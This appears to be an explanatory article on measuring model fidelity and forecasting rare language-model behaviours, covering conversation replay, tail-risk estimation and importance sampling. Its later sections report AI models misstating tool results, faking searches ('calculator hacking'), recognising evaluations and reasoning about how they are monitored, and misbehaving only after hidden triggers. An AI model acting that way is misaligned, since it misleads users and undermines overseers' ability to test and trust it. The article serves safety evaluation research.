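| NIN on CIFAR-10, training and GAN images | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8% to 46.6% |

On MNIST, the two ranges do not overlap, so the student trained on noise was certainly less faithful on the test digits. On CIFAR-10, the ranges overlap almost completely, so we cannot tell from the accuracies whether the GAN images made the student a closer copy as well as a more accurate one. Networks can have similar accuracy and still disagree widely. D'Amour and colleagues found this in ResNet-50 copies trained from different random seeds.

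Measuring fidelity directly would settle the question, and unlabelled images are enough for that.

### Where the copies are scored

These comparisons favour queries that resemble the original dataset, because the researchers score every student on held-out images from that dataset, whatever kind of query it was trained on. Measuring fidelity instead of accuracy would not remove this circularity. Liu, Fusi and Mackey intend their score to work this way, because they want it to reflect only what matters on real test data. They would not expect a student trained on unrealistic images to score well, even if it copied the teacher very accurately on those images.

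Changing the test inputs can reverse the ranking. For example, suppose the teacher is |x| for x between −1 and 1, the student is a straight line, and the real data are all positive.

| Student's queries | Fitted line | Average error on positive inputs | Average error on the whole interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive inputs only | f(x) = x | 0 | 0.5 |
| Whole interval | f(x) = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

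The data-like queries give a perfect copy on the data but the worse copy overall, because a straight line cannot match both halves of the teacher. A student with two ReLUs could match the teacher on the whole interval, and queries from the whole interval would then be the better choice by either measure.

With few inputs, researchers can compare a copy with its original over the whole domain. Braun and colleagues plotted the decisions of the original and the copy side by side for a classifier of points in a plane. Julian and colleagues numerically checked their first collision-avoidance network against every point of the original table.

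For the image networks, the published accuracies support only the conclusion that queries resembling the original images usually give the best copies on such images. They do not show which queries give the best copies on noise, unrelated photographs or inputs near the teacher's decision boundaries. The students trained on noise might well match the teacher most closely on noise, even though they scored worst on digits.

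Settling this would require scoring every student on each kind of input. With 10,000 inputs of each kind, the disagreement rates would be accurate to within about one percentage point. If a student trained only on photographs also matched its teacher on static, the photographs would have been enough to copy the teacher's behaviour well outside the region they came from, at least for students of that design.

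## Language models: token sequences, real prompts and rare outputs

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are numbered pieces of text such as common words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The number of possible 25-token sequences is therefore

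50,257^25 ≈ 3 × 10^117,

and there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens. Besides being too large to enumerate, this space has no natural even grid. Brightness 127 lies next to brightness 128, but the numbering of tokens is arbitrary, so token 500 need not resemble token 501.

### Rating sequences from the whole space

Liu and colleagues used their OmniInput method to extend their study of digit classifiers to language models. As with images, the method combines an estimated output distribution with human ratings to calculate precision and recall over a whole input space. For language models, the output z is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p over the tokens in a sequence, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. A lower z means a more probable text, by this per-token average. At z = 2 the typical probability per token is e^−2, or 13.5%, and at z = 4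 it is 1.8%.

Such sequences make up less than one in 10^74 of the whole space. The probabilities of all 25-token sequences add up to 1, and each sequence with z of 4 or less has a probability of at least e^−100, so there can be at most e^100 of them, or about 3 × 10^43. Uniform sampling would never find one, so the method again needs a sampler that targets rare outputs.

To check the method, Liu and colleagues trained a small model to generate sequences of eight digits whose sum is divisible by 30. They ran the model on all 10^8 possible sequences and found that the sampled counts and precision were very close to the true values. This search was much easier than the one in GPT-2's input space, because even uniform sampling would find a suitable sequence about once in every 26 draws.

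In the larger experiments, people rated how understandable the sampled sequences were, from 0 to 1. They rated 30 sequences for each interval of 0.1 in z.

| Models | Tokens | Range of z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 25 | 2.0 to 4.0 | Mostly understandable, with neither model clearly ahead |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 100 | 4.0 to 5.0 | Mostly hard to understand, with the medium model ahead |
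| Llama 1 and Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 25 | 3.5 to 4.5 | Llama 1 ahead |

The researchers chose these ranges partly based on the samples they had seen. With 25 tokens, GPT-2 small repeated words when z was below 2, and its sequences were hard to understand when z was above 5. The precision and recall therefore describe only a selected part of the input space. OmniInput removes the need to collect a test set, but its users still had to decide which inputs were of interest. The ranges also differ between experiments, so the poorer results at 100 tokens may partly reflect the higher values of z.

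The method can still reveal what a model responds to. Liu and colleagues applied it to a sentiment classifier with 91% test accuracy. The sampled sequences suggested that the classifier relied mainly on positive keywords and made little use of grammar.

A sequence to which a chatbot assigns a high probability, though, is roughly one it might write itself. To learn how the chatbot will behave in use, an investigator needs the messages that people send it.

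### Replaying real conversations

For a chatbot, the counterpart of held-out data is a sample of conversations with its users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release:

1. Choose user messages at random from conversations with the previous model, after removing identifying information.
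2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Use another model to check each response for a fixed list of behaviours, and count how often each occurs.
5. After release, apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

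For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 behaviours. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
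| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search.

Across three releases, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are always much more common than others, so even an uninformative forecast could correlate well. A harder test is whether the replay predicts rates better than assuming that every rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the replay's predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the replay was better overall.

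The replay did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than an assumption of no change for 8 of them. But this comparison favours the replay, because assuming no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor for all of them. A developer also cannot know before release which behaviours will change that much.

The replay did better than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among the changes of at least 1.5-fold that both methods could predict, the replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Among changes of all sizes, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16. Choosing prompts that caused past failures helps show whether those failures persist, but OpenAI notes that the results may then be less informative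 about how often failures occur in ordinary use.

### Why the forecasts missed

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Chance cannot explain the gap, since 200,000 responses would include about 70 cases at the observed rate and only three or four at the predicted rate.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which should have removed any error caused by the old prompts. The largest errors mostly remained, so they came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

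The prompts were a fairly good sample, but the investigators evaluated a slightly different function, because a chatbot's response can depend on its tools and settings as well as its network, and the replay did not reproduce all of them accurately. Williams and colleagues warn that the prompts themselves may become a larger problem if a new model's abilities lead people to use it differently.

Tools are especially hard to replay because their results depend on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. In a separate experiment with programming conversations, the researchers used a language model to imitate the tools, then asked another model which of two endings was real. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra information. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator could use the original conversation, a copy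 of the code, past tool results and read-only network access.

### Inputs that look like tests

A test can also mislead if the model responds differently because the input looks like a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 its own conversations one at a time and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. They also checked its written reasoning for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how its responses would be monitored or judged.

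| Conversations | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

Scheming tests check for covert misbehaviour, and reward-hacking tests check whether a model scores well without doing the task properly. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied heavily on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py.

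A model that can identify a test when asked may not respond differently to it. But in the scheming and reward-hacking tests, a monitor often judged that metagaming had influenced the model's decisions. On a scale from 0 to 100, it rated this influence at an average of 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, compared with 0.08 in real use. OpenAI points out that many of its traditional evaluations also use prompts from real traffic and so avoid the problem of recognisable tests.

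### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers usually cannot use a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the same kind of replay with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their conversations.

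For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted rates were wrong by a factor of less than three on average. Over a wider set of five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11. This accuracy is enough to separate common behaviours from rare ones, but often not enough to tell whether a new model is better than the last. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the predictions were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

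With the public sample, Sheahan and Carroll found multiplicative errors about 37 times as large for behaviours related to tool use or long tasks as for other behaviours. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A larger sample from WildChat would still contain few conversations of the kind they needed.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

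Even a perfectly representative sample can miss rare behaviours. By the zero-failure bound from the section on held-out images, a behaviour must occur about three times in 100,000 responses to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service with a billion conversations a day.

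Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to see further by getting more information from each prompt. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so one harmless response does not show that a prompt is safe. They measure the prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces the behaviour, and convert it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

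A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. If S(ψ) is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ, they assume that for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples, gives a straight line of this kind for many distributions. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the score of the worst of n prompts, they extend the line to the point where S(ψ) = 1/n.

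Under this assumption, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more reductions of a third give elicitation probabilities of 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. The investigator could make this forecast without seeing a harmful response.

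Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used a language model to write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

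Across all settings, the method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The method was within a factor of ten for 72% of forecasts, so a typical forecast was useful. If the average error and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or about 3,000-fold. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

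Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because a model can calculate that directly. The true risk is higher because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers instead sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold.

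The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample and that the highest scores in the sample already follow the straight line. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, though attackers may well adapt their prompts to the model. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, so the evidence does not show how well the method would work for billions of prompts.

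### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Repeated sampling can find harmful outputs that a single answer misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

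To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, it counts as one-thousandth of an answer. Their method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt may be far off for its paraphrases.

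### Rare inputs from a known distribution

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied models that always choose the token with the highest logit, so a rare output can only come from a rare input. They estimated how often small transformers with one, two or four layers would choose a particular token t when inputs were drawn from a stated distribution.

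They defined eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or tokens from Python code, each with independent tokens. They ran the model on 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, random inputs to find tokens that it chose with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Their estimation methods could use only 2^16 = 65,536 runs. At a probability of 10^−9, even the large sample contains only about four occurrences, so the reference value is uncertain by about half.

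Two of their methods use importance sampling, this time on the inputs. If p(x) is the original probability of input x and q(x) is its probability under a distribution that makes t more common, then

P(t) = average over x from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the model chooses t, and 0 otherwise].

Suppose the model chooses t on 2% of the inputs from q, and each of those inputs is 20,000 times as likely under q as under p. The estimate is then 0.02/20,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton can make this correction, unlike the image samplers, because they defined p themselves.

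Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, can estimate the probability of t without finding an input that produces it. It records the model's activations just before the model computes the logits, then splits each record into a part a along a direction chosen for t and a remainder b. Combining every a with every b turns 2^16 records into 2^32 artificial cases. The estimate is the fraction of these cases in which t has the highest logit.

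Combining the parts this way assumes that a and b are independent. The method makes them uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If t requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs, independence gives a probability of 10^−8. The true probability could be anywhere from zero, if the two never occur together, to 10^−4, if they always do.

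Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate q against a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero when the estimate is exact. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. Both importance-sampling methods had lower average losses than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which in turn did better than fitting a bell curve to the logits. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

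Estimates were often zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have these probabilities in a real application. They use a loss that stays finite at zero, and show that the best method depends on how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, which helps it when the penalty for underestimates is high. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves towards the rare output in stages, often did better when the loss penalised both kinds of error about equally.

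These experiments all concern single tokens and small models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply a similar staged search to complete responses, including those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They turn lists of random numbers into prompts and look for extremely long or repetitive responses. At each stage, they keep the most extreme cases and generate more like them. If each stage keeps a tenth of the cases, and half of those left after three stages pass the final threshold, the estimated probability of such an extreme response is 0.1³ × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000.

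Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts are artificial, and the estimated probabilities change considerably with the model used to construct the prompts. The authors say their estimates do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Researchers can use the estimates to compare models on the same artificial distribution. Replaying conversations gives estimates of rates in use, but it cannot measure events this rare.

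### Hidden triggers

If a model misbehaves only after one particular phrase, and the sample doesn't include that phrase, the elicitation probabilities of the sampled prompts need not rise gradually towards the failure, so the line fitted by Jones and colleagues may not predict it. Importance sampling can find the phrase only if its search reaches it.

Importance sampling did better in Wu and Hilton's tests, but they remain interested in estimates from internal activity, partly because these don't require finding an input that produces the rare output. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into an apparently random string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives that string a probability of about 2^−256. They suggest using such methods to check whether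 a model that behaves well in training would behave badly in deployment. The investigator would define a distribution broad enough to include every input the model might receive, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. Doing this for a real chatbot would require much better methods than the ones they tested on single tokens.
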